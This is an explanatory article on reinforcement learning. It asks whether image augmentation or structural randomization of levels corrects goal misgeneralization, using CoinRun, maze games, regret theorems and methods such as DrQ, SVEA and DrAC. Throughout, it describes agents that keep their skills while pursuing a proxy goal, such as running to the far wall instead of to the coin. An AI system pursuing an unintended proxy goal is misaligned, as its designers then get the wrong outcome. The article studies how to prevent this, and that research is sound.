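# Image Augmentation and Structural Randomization as Remedies for Wrong Goals in Reinforcement Learning

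## What do image augmentation and structural randomization each change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The designers choose the reward to represent what they want done. Even when they choose it correctly, the agent can learn a different goal that happened to coincide with the intended one throughout training, and it may keep pursuing that goal in situations where the two no longer coincide.

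Two remedies for this come up repeatedly in the research literature. Image augmentation, also called observation augmentation, randomly alters the pictures the agent learns from by cropping them, recolouring them or passing them through random filters. Structural randomization alters the environment itself: its layout, where the objects lie, the physics, or what has to happen for a reward. Both make the training data more varied, and papers often mention them together, sometimes under one name. A small video game can illustrate how they differ.

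### CoinRun and its vocabulary

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing whether agents can play levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. An episode (one play-through) ends when the character dies, when it gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A near-perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level.

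The state is the actual situation in the game at one time step, including the positions and speeds of the character, the coin and the enemies. The agent receives only an observation of the state, which in CoinRun is a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character. An observation can leave out part of the state. For instance, a single still image does not show velocity, so Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the upper left corner of each image to encode the character's horizontal and vertical speed.

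A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Training looks for a policy with a high return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for slightly less. The return is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. Cobbe and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999. With a coin worth 10, an agent that reaches it after 200 steps gets a return of about 8.2, and one that takes 500 steps gets about 6.1, so training favors policies that reach the coin sooner.

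A level is one instance of the environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) represents a level as a parameter $\theta$ that fixes how an episode begins and how the environment responds to each action. A policy $\pi$ has expected return $V(\pi;\theta)$ in that level, and ordinary training tries to maximize the average of $V(\pi;\theta)$ over the training levels.

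An algorithm generates CoinRun's levels, a technique known as procedural generation. A random number, the seed, determines the whole level. The generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. With $2^{32}$ seeds available, an agent rarely sees the same level twice, even in long training runs.

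CoinRun later became the first of the 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built on the same principle and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The suite supplies most of the test beds in this field. In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open matching locks and reach a gem. To test generalization, researchers usually train an agent on a limited set of levels, 200 on the easy setting or 500 on the hard one, then measure its score on levels drawn from the full range.

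### A goal that fits the training levels by accident

The intended goal in CoinRun is to get the coin. The generator changes almost everything about a level from one seed to the next, but it always puts the coin at the right-hand end. A policy that runs right and dodges obstacles therefore collects the coin in every level it survives, whether or not the coin influences its choices. "Move right" is a proxy goal for "get the coin", meaning a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour on the training levels. "Go to the wall" fits the training levels just as well in the version of the game that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where the coin lies next to a wall.

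Suppose someone puts the coin on a ledge halfway along, off the direct route. An agent that clears every obstacle but runs past the ledge to the far wall has kept its skill and used it to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues, who later ran experiments with the coin moved, call this behaviour goal misgeneralization. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, such as falling into the first chasm. Under their formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its behaviour there must be more probable under a model of an agent seeking some reward than under a model of a policy with no objective. "Goal" here summarizes how an agent behaves, without assuming anything about what goes on inside its neural network.

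The level with the coin on the ledge is a distinguishing level, one in which pursuing the proxy goal earns less than pursuing the intended goal. Regret puts a number on the loss. It is the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent actually gets, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues write as

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

If the best player can fetch that coin in 200 steps, the agent that runs past it has a return of 0 and a regret of about 8.2. In a standard CoinRun level, the same agent may have a regret close to zero.

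A visual shortcut is a different fault, and the one that image augmentation most obviously addresses. The agent relies on a feature of the image that is irrelevant to the task. For example, it might have learned to jump whenever a certain background pattern scrolls into view, because a saw happened to follow that pattern in the training levels. If the background changes, the agent jumps at the wrong moment, even though its goal may be sound.

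### What augmentation does to the picture

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, define observation augmentation as changing only the observation and keeping its action and reward. The game itself does not change. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, for example, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) alter images when the program samples them from stored or recent experience for the next learning step. Agents often receive several consecutive frames at once so that they can infer motion. Laskin and colleagues apply the same random change to every frame in such a stack, because shifting each one differently would distort the motion.

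The operations that recur most often are these:

- Random crop cuts a patch at a random position out of a larger frame; Laskin and colleagues render 100 by 100 pixels and keep 84 by 84.
- Random shift pads the edges of the image and then crops it back to its original size, which moves the whole scene by a few pixels (at most four in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), which pads by repeating the pixels at the border).
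- Colour jitter adds random noise to the hue, saturation and brightness of the image.
- Greyscale removes the colour from an image with some set probability.
- Cutout covers a random rectangle with black, or with a random colour in the variant that Cobbe and colleagues tried on CoinRun.
- Random convolution, which comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, passes the image through a neural-network layer with random weights and so changes its colours.
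- Random overlay blends the image with an unrelated photograph; in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) the mixture is half and half, and the photographs come from a collection of 1.8 million scenes.
- Flip mirrors the image, usually left to right.

None of these augmentations changes the game's state, dynamics or reward. Whether the altered image still matches the recorded action and reward depends on the task. A mirrored CoinRun image shows a level that runs to the left, but the action stored with it is still "right". *rQdia* (2025) makes the same point about rotation, using the example of an agent rewarded for moving right, and Ma and colleagues warn that flips and rotations can produce errors unless the actions change along with the image.

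Other operations can delete information that the agent needs. A crop that trimmed the upper left corner in the original CoinRun would remove the squares that show the agent's speed. In the Procgen game Plunder, a marker at the bottom of the screen shows the colour of the ships the player should sink, and greyscale could make friend and enemy hard to tell apart. Choosing an augmentation therefore means assuming that the task does not depend on whatever it scrambles.

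### What structural randomization does to the level

Structural randomization changes the game itself, before any image is rendered. Procgen has examples of most of its forms. Maze generates a new wall layout for each level, on grids from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. Heist places its locks and keys at random, as long as the level stays solvable. Dodgeball varies the number of enemies, and FruitBot varies the number of good and bad objects. Plunder randomly chooses which types of ship are friendly and which are hostile for each level, so what earns reward also changes.

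Procgen, however, varies little of its games' physics beyond constants such as the health of the boss in Bossfight. Robotics has better examples of randomized physics. Researchers have trained robot controllers in simulators that randomly choose a new friction coefficient, or a new delay between command and movement, for each run.

Structural changes alter which states the agent visits and, usually, which actions are best, as when a new wall forces it to take a different route. Most of these changes also appear in the image, which makes them easy to confuse with augmentation, although a change in friction may not be visible in any single frame. Image augmentation doesn't change the game itself. However strongly a filter distorts a frame of CoinRun, the coin stays in the same place in the game, and the reward for reaching it stays the same.

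### One name for two kinds of change

Changing parts of the scene that have no bearing on the task, such as the texture of a table or the colour of the sky, falls between filtering the finished image and adding a wall. In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat the image as the output of a mapping $q$ from states to observations, which is in effect the renderer. A "post-rendering" intervention, such as a crop, acts on the image after $q$ has produced it. A "rendering" intervention replaces $q$ with another version that draws the same state with different textures, colours or camera angles. Neither changes the dynamics or the reward. Interventions that do, such as adding a wall, form a third class.

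| What varies | Example in CoinRun | What the designer needs | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | Crop the frame; blend in a photograph | The image | Observation or image augmentation |
| Irrelevant parts of the scene | Draw the same level with another background | Usually the renderer | Visual domain randomization |
| Parts the reward depends on | Move the coin; add a chasm | The level generator or simulator | Structural randomization, or again domain randomization |

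Which visual details are irrelevant depends on the task. Mozifian and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that must reach a red target. Changing the table's colour is harmless, but changing the target's colour can make the observation inconsistent with the reward, even if the change comes from a filter applied to the finished image.

The last column of the table explains much of the confusion in the literature. Mozifian and colleagues credit the term "domain randomization" to *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017), which involved no reinforcement learning. Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network on simulated images to locate an object on a table, and wanted it to work on real webcam photographs. Their simulator was crude, so they varied it heavily, hoping the real world would look like one more variation. The detectors located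 real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average.

Their variations already covered all three classes: random noise on the images; textures, lights and camera position; and the position of every object on the table, which the network had to predict.

Tobin and colleagues focused on the simulator's appearance but held that domain randomization could in principle apply to any difference between simulation and reality. They counted earlier work on randomized physics as domain randomization, as well as a flight controller that Sadeghi and Levine had trained on varied 3D scenes and textures. This broad definition makes sense to an engineer, because colour textures and friction coefficients are both simulator settings. An engineer can vary either one by drawing values at random, training on the result, and looking for a policy that does well on average. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) describes randomizing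 observations and randomizing dynamics as two applications of one technique, and practitioners often combine them.

Later authors draw the line between image augmentation and domain randomization in different places. Mozifian and colleagues restrict the term "domain randomization" to changes in rendering. Ma and colleagues leave domain randomization out of their survey because, unlike augmentation, it requires access to the simulator's internal parameters. Cobbe and colleagues, however, remark that their coloured cutout, which only changes pixels, closely resembles domain randomization, and *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* lists domain randomization next to random convolution among the "strong" augmentations. A report that domain randomization helped an agent generalize is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenters randomized.

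Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the term most broadly, for any training on situations sampled from a fixed distribution. Their definition doesn't specify which features must vary. Standard CoinRun with a fresh seed for each episode meets it, since the scenery and platforms change from level to level, even though the coin is always at the right-hand end.

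## Why can altered images leave a wrong goal in place?

Standard CoinRun's generator can produce billions of different levels, but an agent loses little in any of them by ignoring the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned this kind of observation into two definitions, which let us work out what filtering the images can do about a proxy goal.

### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

A level $\theta$ fixes the starting states and transitions but not the reward, so one can score the same level under both the intended goal $R$ and the proxy goal $\tilde R$. A policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to actions given the level and the state, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is its expected return under $R$.

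A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

In Cheese in the Corner, one of their games, a mouse moves through a walled grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. If the cheese lies in that corner, a shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. A level is also non-distinguishing if walls cut the mouse off from both the cheese and the corner, because every policy then earns zero under either goal.

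A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy earns an intended return more than $C$ below the best possible. For example, suppose the cheese is within reach in the middle of the maze and walls seal off the corner. Every policy then earns zero under the proxy, so every policy is optimal for it, whether or not it reaches the cheese. Training in this level penalizes only the policies that never reach the cheese, which is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing. With $C = 0$, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing.

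### Why a filter cannot change a level's class

The definitions depend on the starting states, transitions, rewards, discount factor and set of available policies, with no mention of images. Observation augmentation does not change the first four.

It might seem that augmentation changes the policies, since the agent now acts on altered pictures. Write $o(\theta,s)$ for the original image and $f(o,\nu)$ for the altered one, where $\nu$ stands for the random numbers behind the crop or the colour change. If the filter draws fresh random numbers at each step, an agent that acts on altered images behaves in each state according to

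$$\bar\pi(a\mid\theta,s)=\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\pi(a\mid f(o(\theta,s),\nu))\big].$$

This is still a rule that gives action probabilities for a level and a state, so it is already one of the policies the definitions cover. The filter therefore changes neither $\arg\max$ set, and the level keeps its class.

If all the training levels are non-distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly earns the highest possible intended return in every level, so its regret is zero. If it can still act on the altered images as it did on the originals, its return stays at that maximum. A policy that pursues the intended goal can only match that return, so reinforcement learning, which favours policies that earn more, does not favour it over the proxy policy.

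The same holds when the program augments only stored experience and the agent plays on clean images. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* states the condition that a suitable transformation should meet:

$$Q(s,a)=Q(f(s,\nu),a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. In a standard CoinRun level, running right is the best action at most steps, whether the agent is after the coin or the far wall. The condition therefore makes running right equally valuable in the altered frame. A well-chosen augmentation may even make the wrong goal more dependable, since the agent learns to run right under a wider range of appearances. That last step is an inference from the formula.

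The derivation concerns return, but other factors also influence what a network learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because they depend on simpler features. A filter that made the coin easier or harder to pick out could therefore change which of two goals with equal return the agent learns. We can't determine from the definitions how often this happens.

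### Unreadable cues and unprofitable goals

Augmentation can defeat a proxy in one way, by using a filter that destroys the cue the proxy policy relies on. The policy can then no longer act on the altered images, as the argument above assumed it could. A cue is unreadable, in the strict sense, when the altered images have the same probability distribution whatever value the cue had in the original.

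Abdel Sadek and colleagues introduced a notation that can describe this, although they used it for a different purpose. When the agent sees only part of its environment, they restrict the full set of policies $\Pi$ to a subset $\Phi$ of policies that behave identically in situations that look identical to the agent. A filter that completely erases a cue removes from $\Phi$ every policy that responds to the cue. The levels keep their class over the full set $\Pi$, but the agent can no longer carry out the proxy policy.

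Structural randomization leaves the cue visible, but pursuing the proxy no longer earns the reward. When the coin sits on a ledge halfway along the level, the far wall looks the same, but an agent that runs to it misses the coin.

How well augmentation works therefore depends on whether a designer can erase the cue without removing the information the agent needs to navigate.

Randomly recolouring every training image makes colour cues unusable but preserves shapes and positions, which are all that most navigation needs. Turning only half the images grey is less effective, because the policy can still follow colour in the other half and has to find a different cue only for the grey ones. If the intended goal depends on colour, these changes also remove information the policy needs.

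In Cheese in the Corner, the agent receives the whole maze as a 15 by 15 grid, so the top-left corner always occupies the same cell. A designer could place that grid at a random position inside a larger blank frame. The agent could then no longer identify the corner by its cell, while the mouse, walls and cheese would keep their relative positions, which are all it needs to find a route. But the agent could still recognize the corner as the place where two outer walls meet, and could learn to go there instead of to a fixed cell, ignoring the cheese.

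When the wrong goal is "go to the corner", erasing the corner from the image is much harder. A patch over the corner also covers the cheese, which lies there in every training level, and a filter that removes the outer walls also removes information about where the mouse can move.

The proxy goal "go right" requires almost no visual cues. An agent can press "right" even when the screen is black. It needs the image only to see the obstacles it must jump over, and the intended goal requires seeing those too.

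These judgements about what the images contain were made without training any agents, but they suggest why augmentation is promising against visual shortcuts and weak against goals of moving in a particular direction or reaching a particular place.

### How rare can distinguishing levels be?

Training sets are seldom perfectly uniform and may include a few distinguishing levels. Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers this case. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Since no real training run is perfect, assume only that it ends with some policy whose average intended return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then at least one policy that training might end with is optimal for the proxy in deployment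 and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best intended return there.

The proof constructs that policy. In every $C$-distinguishing level, let it follow a proxy-optimal course that loses more than $C$, which exists by definition. In every other level, let it follow any proxy-optimal course, which is also optimal for the intended goal. Write $V^*_{\text{dist}}$ and $V^*_{\text{non}}$ for the best average intended returns on the distinguishing and non-distinguishing training levels, and $V^*_{\text{train}}$ for the best over all of them. Even if the policy earns nothing in the distinguishing levels, its average training return is at least

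$$(1-\alpha)V^*_{\text{non}} = V^*_{\text{train}}-\alpha V^*_{\text{dist}} \ge V^*_{\text{train}}-\alpha \ge V^*_{\text{train}}-\varepsilon ,$$

so it counts as nearly optimal. In deployment it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels, hence more than $\beta C$ on average.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 training levels are distinguishing, so that $\alpha = 0.01$. A proxy policy that earns 1 in the ordinary levels and 0 in the distinguishing ones averages 0.99 out of a possible 1.00. A clumsy agent that always goes for the coin but dies in 2% of levels of either kind averages 0.98, so its training return is lower. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the proxy policy averages 0.10 and the clumsy agent still averages 0.98.

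Augmentation doesn't change $\alpha$. If the training set contains no distinguishing levels, the theorem applies even with $\varepsilon = 0$, so flawless training on augmented images still permits the proxy policy, provided the cue stays readable. If the set already contains some distinguishing levels, so that $\alpha$ is above zero, augmentation could help slightly by bringing training closer to the optimum. In the example, a run that ended within 0.005 of the best return could not have produced a policy that loses 0.01.

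Theorem 1 shows that a bad outcome is possible but does not establish that it is likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they do not model inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others. They also prove, in Theorem 2, that the bad outcome cannot occur under an idealized form of training that minimizes regret on the worst levels an adversary can find.

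### Mirrored images with swapped actions

Mirroring falls between image augmentation and structural randomization. Flipping only the image makes it inconsistent with the recorded action. If the program also swaps "left" and "right" in the action, the two match again, but they now belong to a different level.

Several methods use this. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) notes that flipping the Pong screen upside down swaps the up and down actions. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) flips an indoor robot's camera image left to right, swaps "turn left" and "turn right", and reverses the sign of the recorded sideways movement and rotation. This simulates a robot in a house with the mirror-image floor plan. *Invariant Transform Experience Replay* (2019) states the general requirement that a symmetry must turn feasible trajectories into feasible ones. The symmetry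 also preserves reward if the transformed trajectory has the same rewards in the same order.

Cheese in the Corner meets the requirement exactly. Let $M$ mirror a maze, a state or an action from left to right. A step to the left succeeds in maze $\theta$ if there is no wall on the left, which is precisely when a step to the right succeeds in the mirrored maze $M\theta$. Hence

$$\mathcal{T}(M\theta, Ms, Ma) = M\,\mathcal{T}(\theta,s,a),$$

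where $\mathcal{T}$ gives the next state. Reaching the cheese still earns 1. A recorded step in $\theta$ therefore becomes a valid step in $M\theta$, a maze with the cheese in the top-right corner. If the mouse can reach the cheese, that maze is a distinguishing level for "go to the top-left corner". The operation edits stored data and never touches the level generator, yet the agent learns from a structurally different level.

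The same reasoning shows which proxies mirroring would penalize and which would survive, assuming that the program mirrors half of the training data:

| Proxy goal | Situation in the mirrored levels | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Run right (CoinRun) | The coin lies at the left end | Penalized |
| Run to the end opposite the start (CoinRun) | The coin still lies there | Survives |
| Go to the top-left corner (maze) | The cheese lies in the top-right corner | Penalized |
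| Go to whichever top corner holds the cheese (maze) | The cheese lies in one of the two | Survives |

The last policy uses the cheese's position only to choose between two corners, and training does not determine what it does when the cheese is in the middle of the maze. Mirroring also cannot put CoinRun's coin on a ledge, because it only moves the coin from one end of the level to the other.

The penalty weakens if the agent can recognize mirrored data. *REKI* (2026), a method for training robot models, mirrors half the samples in several of its fine-tuning runs and marks each mirrored one with a label at the start of the prompt. With such a label, a CoinRun agent could learn to run right in ordinary levels and left in labelled ones, and would still run past a coin on a ledge. Flipping the image can also add a label by accident. In the original CoinRun, it moves the squares that encode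 speed from the upper left corner to the upper right, so the agent could recognize a mirrored level by their position. (The horizontal speed would also need its sign reversed.) Cheese in the Corner is safer because its random walls look much the same when mirrored, and only the position of the cheese shows that a maze has been flipped.

Designers also have to know whether the reflection changes the reward. *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (2023) gives a case where it does. The simulated robot Ant earns reward for moving forward, and swapping its front and back legs turns forward motion into backward motion, so the sign of that part of the reward flips. For Ant, the direction is the goal. Designers can't tell from the recorded images whether direction is the goal or only a proxy for it, so they must already know.

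There is some evidence that mirrored data can stand in for data from a mirrored workspace. In *MirrorDuo*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to imitate human demonstrations of picking up a plush toy on the right and putting it in a bin on the left. They mirrored the images, arm positions and movements in about half of each training batch, then tested the arm with the layout reversed. It succeeded in 20% of 30 trials with no demonstrations of the reversed layout and in 83.3% with five, close to its 86.7% in the original layout. Without mirroring, the same method succeeded in 0% and 3.3%. Mirrored images of a real robot are slightly wrong because parts of the arm appear on the side where they never are, and in simulation the transfer generally improved when they also made the policy less sensitive to appearance. Their experiments involved no reward and no planted proxy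 goal, so they did not test the table above, which remains a derivation.

### Randomizing the right thing

Changing the environment does not automatically produce distinguishing levels. If a designer varies the friction of CoinRun's floors, the agent has to learn to brake earlier on slippery ground, but the coin still lies at the right-hand end, so running to the far wall works as well as running to the coin. Langosco and colleagues make the same point about Procgen's varied layouts, which force agents to learn general skills but don't by themselves prevent goal misgeneralization. In Cheese in the Corner, adding walls or moving the mouse's starting point leaves a level non-distinguishing as long as the cheese stays in its corner.

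The feature that has to vary depends on the proxy. In Keys and Chests, another of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' games, the mouse earns reward for opening chests and needs one key for each. The proxy is to value keys for their own sake. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the proxy loses little reward because nearly every key is worth collecting. Shuffling the positions of the keys and chests in these levels would rarely distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse following the proxy takes detours for keys it cannot use.

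In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) call a correlation between two variables spurious when neither causes the other and a third variable, the confounder, influences both. Their example is a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night, because people are more active during the day. The car may learn to judge traffic by brightness and fail on the evening of a special event, when traffic is heavy after dark. In CoinRun, the confounder is the length of the level, which determines the positions of both the last wall and the coin.

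An agent that learns by trial and error can experiment only with its own actions, and no action in CoinRun moves the coin. Someone with control of the simulator can move it. Ding and colleagues compare domain randomization to a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers assign a treatment at random so that nothing else about the patients predicts who receives it. Likewise, if the coin's position is randomized, the far wall no longer predicts the reward. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) describes such interventions as making it no longer beneficial to rely on the correlation. Image augmentation randomizes only the agent's record of events, as if researchers smudged the patients' charts without changing how the drug was assigned, so the far wall still predicts the reward.

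As in a randomized trial, the coin's position must be drawn independently of everything else. If the generator moved the coin only in levels with a blue background, an agent could learn to look for the coin in those levels and run right in all others. Mozifian and colleagues point out that ordinary domain randomization and data augmentation do not explicitly account for spurious correlations, and they add a training objective that favours behaviour that stays the same across randomized conditions.

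A trial also tests only the factors that someone chose to randomize. Ding and colleagues consider this choice the harder problem in complex systems, and note that designers usually cannot manipulate the factors at all outside a simulator. Adding more variation does not replace choosing the right factors, since *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that randomizing irrelevant features can degrade a robot's performance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that training can include distinguishing levels once something has identified them, and that the reward in those levels is correct, so the designer need not know the proxy in advance.

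## How does image augmentation train agents, and what does it repair?

What a network learns from a filtered image depends on whether the filter leaves the best action unchanged and on where the image enters the learning rule. In several early attempts, strong filters slowed training or made it fail, and researchers designed most of the methods below to prevent that. With these methods, agents did far better in environments with unfamiliar colours and backgrounds.

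### Averaging over altered images

Value-based methods train a network to estimate the expected return $Q(s,a)$, with a stack of recent frames standing in for the state. The program stores each step of play (the state, the action, the reward and the next state $s'$) in a replay buffer. For each record it draws from the buffer, it computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s',a')$$

and adjusts the network so that $Q(s,a)$ moves closer to $y$. Here $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the same network, so the network learns partly from its own earlier guesses, which researchers call bootstrapping. When actions are continuous, like the forces on a robot's joints, the program cannot search through all of them for the maximum. A second network, the actor, then chooses $a'$, and the value network takes the name of critic. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the algorithm underneath most of the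 value-based methods here, works this way.

SAC learns poorly from images alone. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* demonstrates this on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker and a cart that has to swing up a pole. Larger image-processing networks, with up to 2.4 million parameters, scored lower than small ones with 220,000, a sign of overfitting. Randomly shifting the images by up to four pixels removed most of the difference. Laskin and colleagues measured an even larger effect with their plain augmentation method, RAD, on the task of making the walker walk, where the maximum score is about 1,000. After 500,000 steps, SAC scored 42 without augmentation and 918 with random crops. An agent that received the joint positions and speeds as numbers scored 948.

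They also tested the two effects of cropping separately. Masking the margins of the image had little effect. Placing the whole image at a random position inside a larger blank frame helped, and in some cases two spare pixels were enough. Training on the same scene in slightly different positions apparently helps the network.

DrQ, the method in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, adds averaging. It draws $K$ random alterations of the next state for the target and $M$ random alterations of the current state for the estimate:

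$$y_i = r_i + \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar Q\big(f(s_i',\nu'_{i,k}),a'_{i,k}\big), \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(Q\big(f(s_i,\nu_{i,m}),a_i\big)-y_i\Big)^2 .$$

$N$ is the number of transitions in the batch, $f$ is the augmentation with random parameters $\nu$, and $a'_{i,k}$ is the action the actor chooses for the augmented image. A suitable augmentation does not change a state's true value, but it slightly changes the network's estimate. Averaging over $K$ independent draws of $\nu$ divides the variance these changes cause by $K$. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that DrQ's targets and critic loss both vary less than RAD's.

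With $K = M = 1$, DrQ is the same as RAD apart from details such as the choice of filter. DrQ's main experiments use $K = M = 2$. On the walking task, DrQ scored 612 after 100,000 steps and RAD scored 504, with standard deviations of 164 and 191. After 500,000 steps they scored 921 and 918. Averaging may therefore speed up early learning, but on this task most of the gain comes from the shift or crop. DrQ's successor in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) keeps the four-pixel shift and improves other parts of the algorithm.

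These scores come from the environment where each agent trained, so they measure how fast and how well it learned. Training an agent to handle new scenery requires stronger filters.

### Strong filters and unstable targets

Random convolution or an overlaid photograph changes an image far more than a four-pixel shift does. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) traces the resulting instability in Q-learning to two causes.

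One is the target. When the program filters the next state as well as the current one, the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q\big(f(s',\nu'),a'\big),$$

which jumps about with every new draw of $\nu'$ even if nothing else has changed. The network then chases a moving value. Since later targets use what it learned from earlier ones, an error can feed on itself until training diverges. Actor-critic methods have a further source of error, because the actor must also choose $a'$ from a distorted picture.

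Hansen and colleagues call the other cause over-regularization. Learning a task well enough in the training environment is already hard, and if every image the network sees is heavily distorted, those images dominate its updates and make its value estimates worse for clean images too. Hansen and colleagues tested DrQ agents that had finished training with small shifts, comparing their value estimates for the same observation before and after distorting it. Random convolution, random overlay and a geometric jitter all changed the estimates considerably.

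Their method, SVEA, computes the target from the clean next state and trains the online estimate on both the clean and the filtered version of the current state:

$$\text{loss} = w_1\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2 + w_2\big(Q(f(s,\nu),a)-y\big)^2, \qquad y = r+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s',a').$$

The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both 0.5 in most of the experiments. The actor trains only on clean images, which still include the small random shift applied to every image. It still works in new scenery because it shares its image-processing layers with the critic, which has learned to give the filtered image the same value as the clean one.

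Hansen and colleagues compared SVEA with DrQ under six filters on five control tasks. SVEA learned faster in 27 of the 30 combinations. Raising $K$ and $M$ also stabilized DrQ, but DrQ then needed about six times as much computing time to match SVEA. The difference was clearer on a simulated robot arm that had to push a cube to a red mark. DrQ without strong filters succeeded in 76% of attempts in the training environment and 26% in test environments with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. Adding random convolution to DrQ lowered these success rates to 13% and 12%, whereas SVEA with the same filter reached 72% and 48%.

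*Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that complex filters in the target can work if the program updates the network more often. It also describes an early test for whether a filter counts as complex, which compares the network's internal features for different filtered versions of an image after about 100,000 steps.

SODA, the method in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, uses only clean images for reinforcement learning, including the value loss. A separate prediction task trains the image-processing layers to produce features for a filtered image that match those of the clean one.

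### Why plain augmentation distorts policy-gradient updates

On Procgen, researchers mostly use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. PPO plays for a while with the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and then makes several updates from the same data. It estimates the advantage $\hat A(s,a)$ of each action, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected, and maximizes

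$$J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,\hat A(s,a)\right].$$

The ratio corrects for the policy changing during the updates while the data stay the same. At the first update the two policies are identical, so the ratio is 1. PPO also stops rewarding the policy for moving the ratio outside a narrow band, here 0.8 to 1.2, so that no single update goes too far.

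RAD filters the stored images and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) points out that the numerator of PPO's probability ratio then becomes $\pi_\theta(a\mid f(s))$, although the agent chose its action after seeing $s$. Suppose the network gives jumping a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.2 on a recoloured copy. The ratio is 0.25 even though the policy has not changed, so a good jump gets a quarter of its proper weight in the update. If the probabilities are reversed, the ratio is 4, which PPO caps at 1.2, and a good jump has no influence on the policy. According to the paper, filtering the image in the denominator too does not help, because the agent did not draw its actions from that distribution either.

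Their own method, DrAC, computes the PPO objective on clean images and uses filtered images only in two added consistency losses. One concerns the policy and the other the value function $V$, which estimates the return to expect from a state:

$$G_\pi = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid f(s,\nu))}, \qquad G_V = \big(V(s)-V(f(s,\nu))\big)^2,$$

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi+G_V).$$

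$G_\pi$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the agent gives each action the same probability on both images. The best weight $\alpha_r$ found in the search was 0.1. Training adjusts only the altered-image side of each loss, so the agent's behaviour on the clean image is a fixed target for its behaviour on the altered one.

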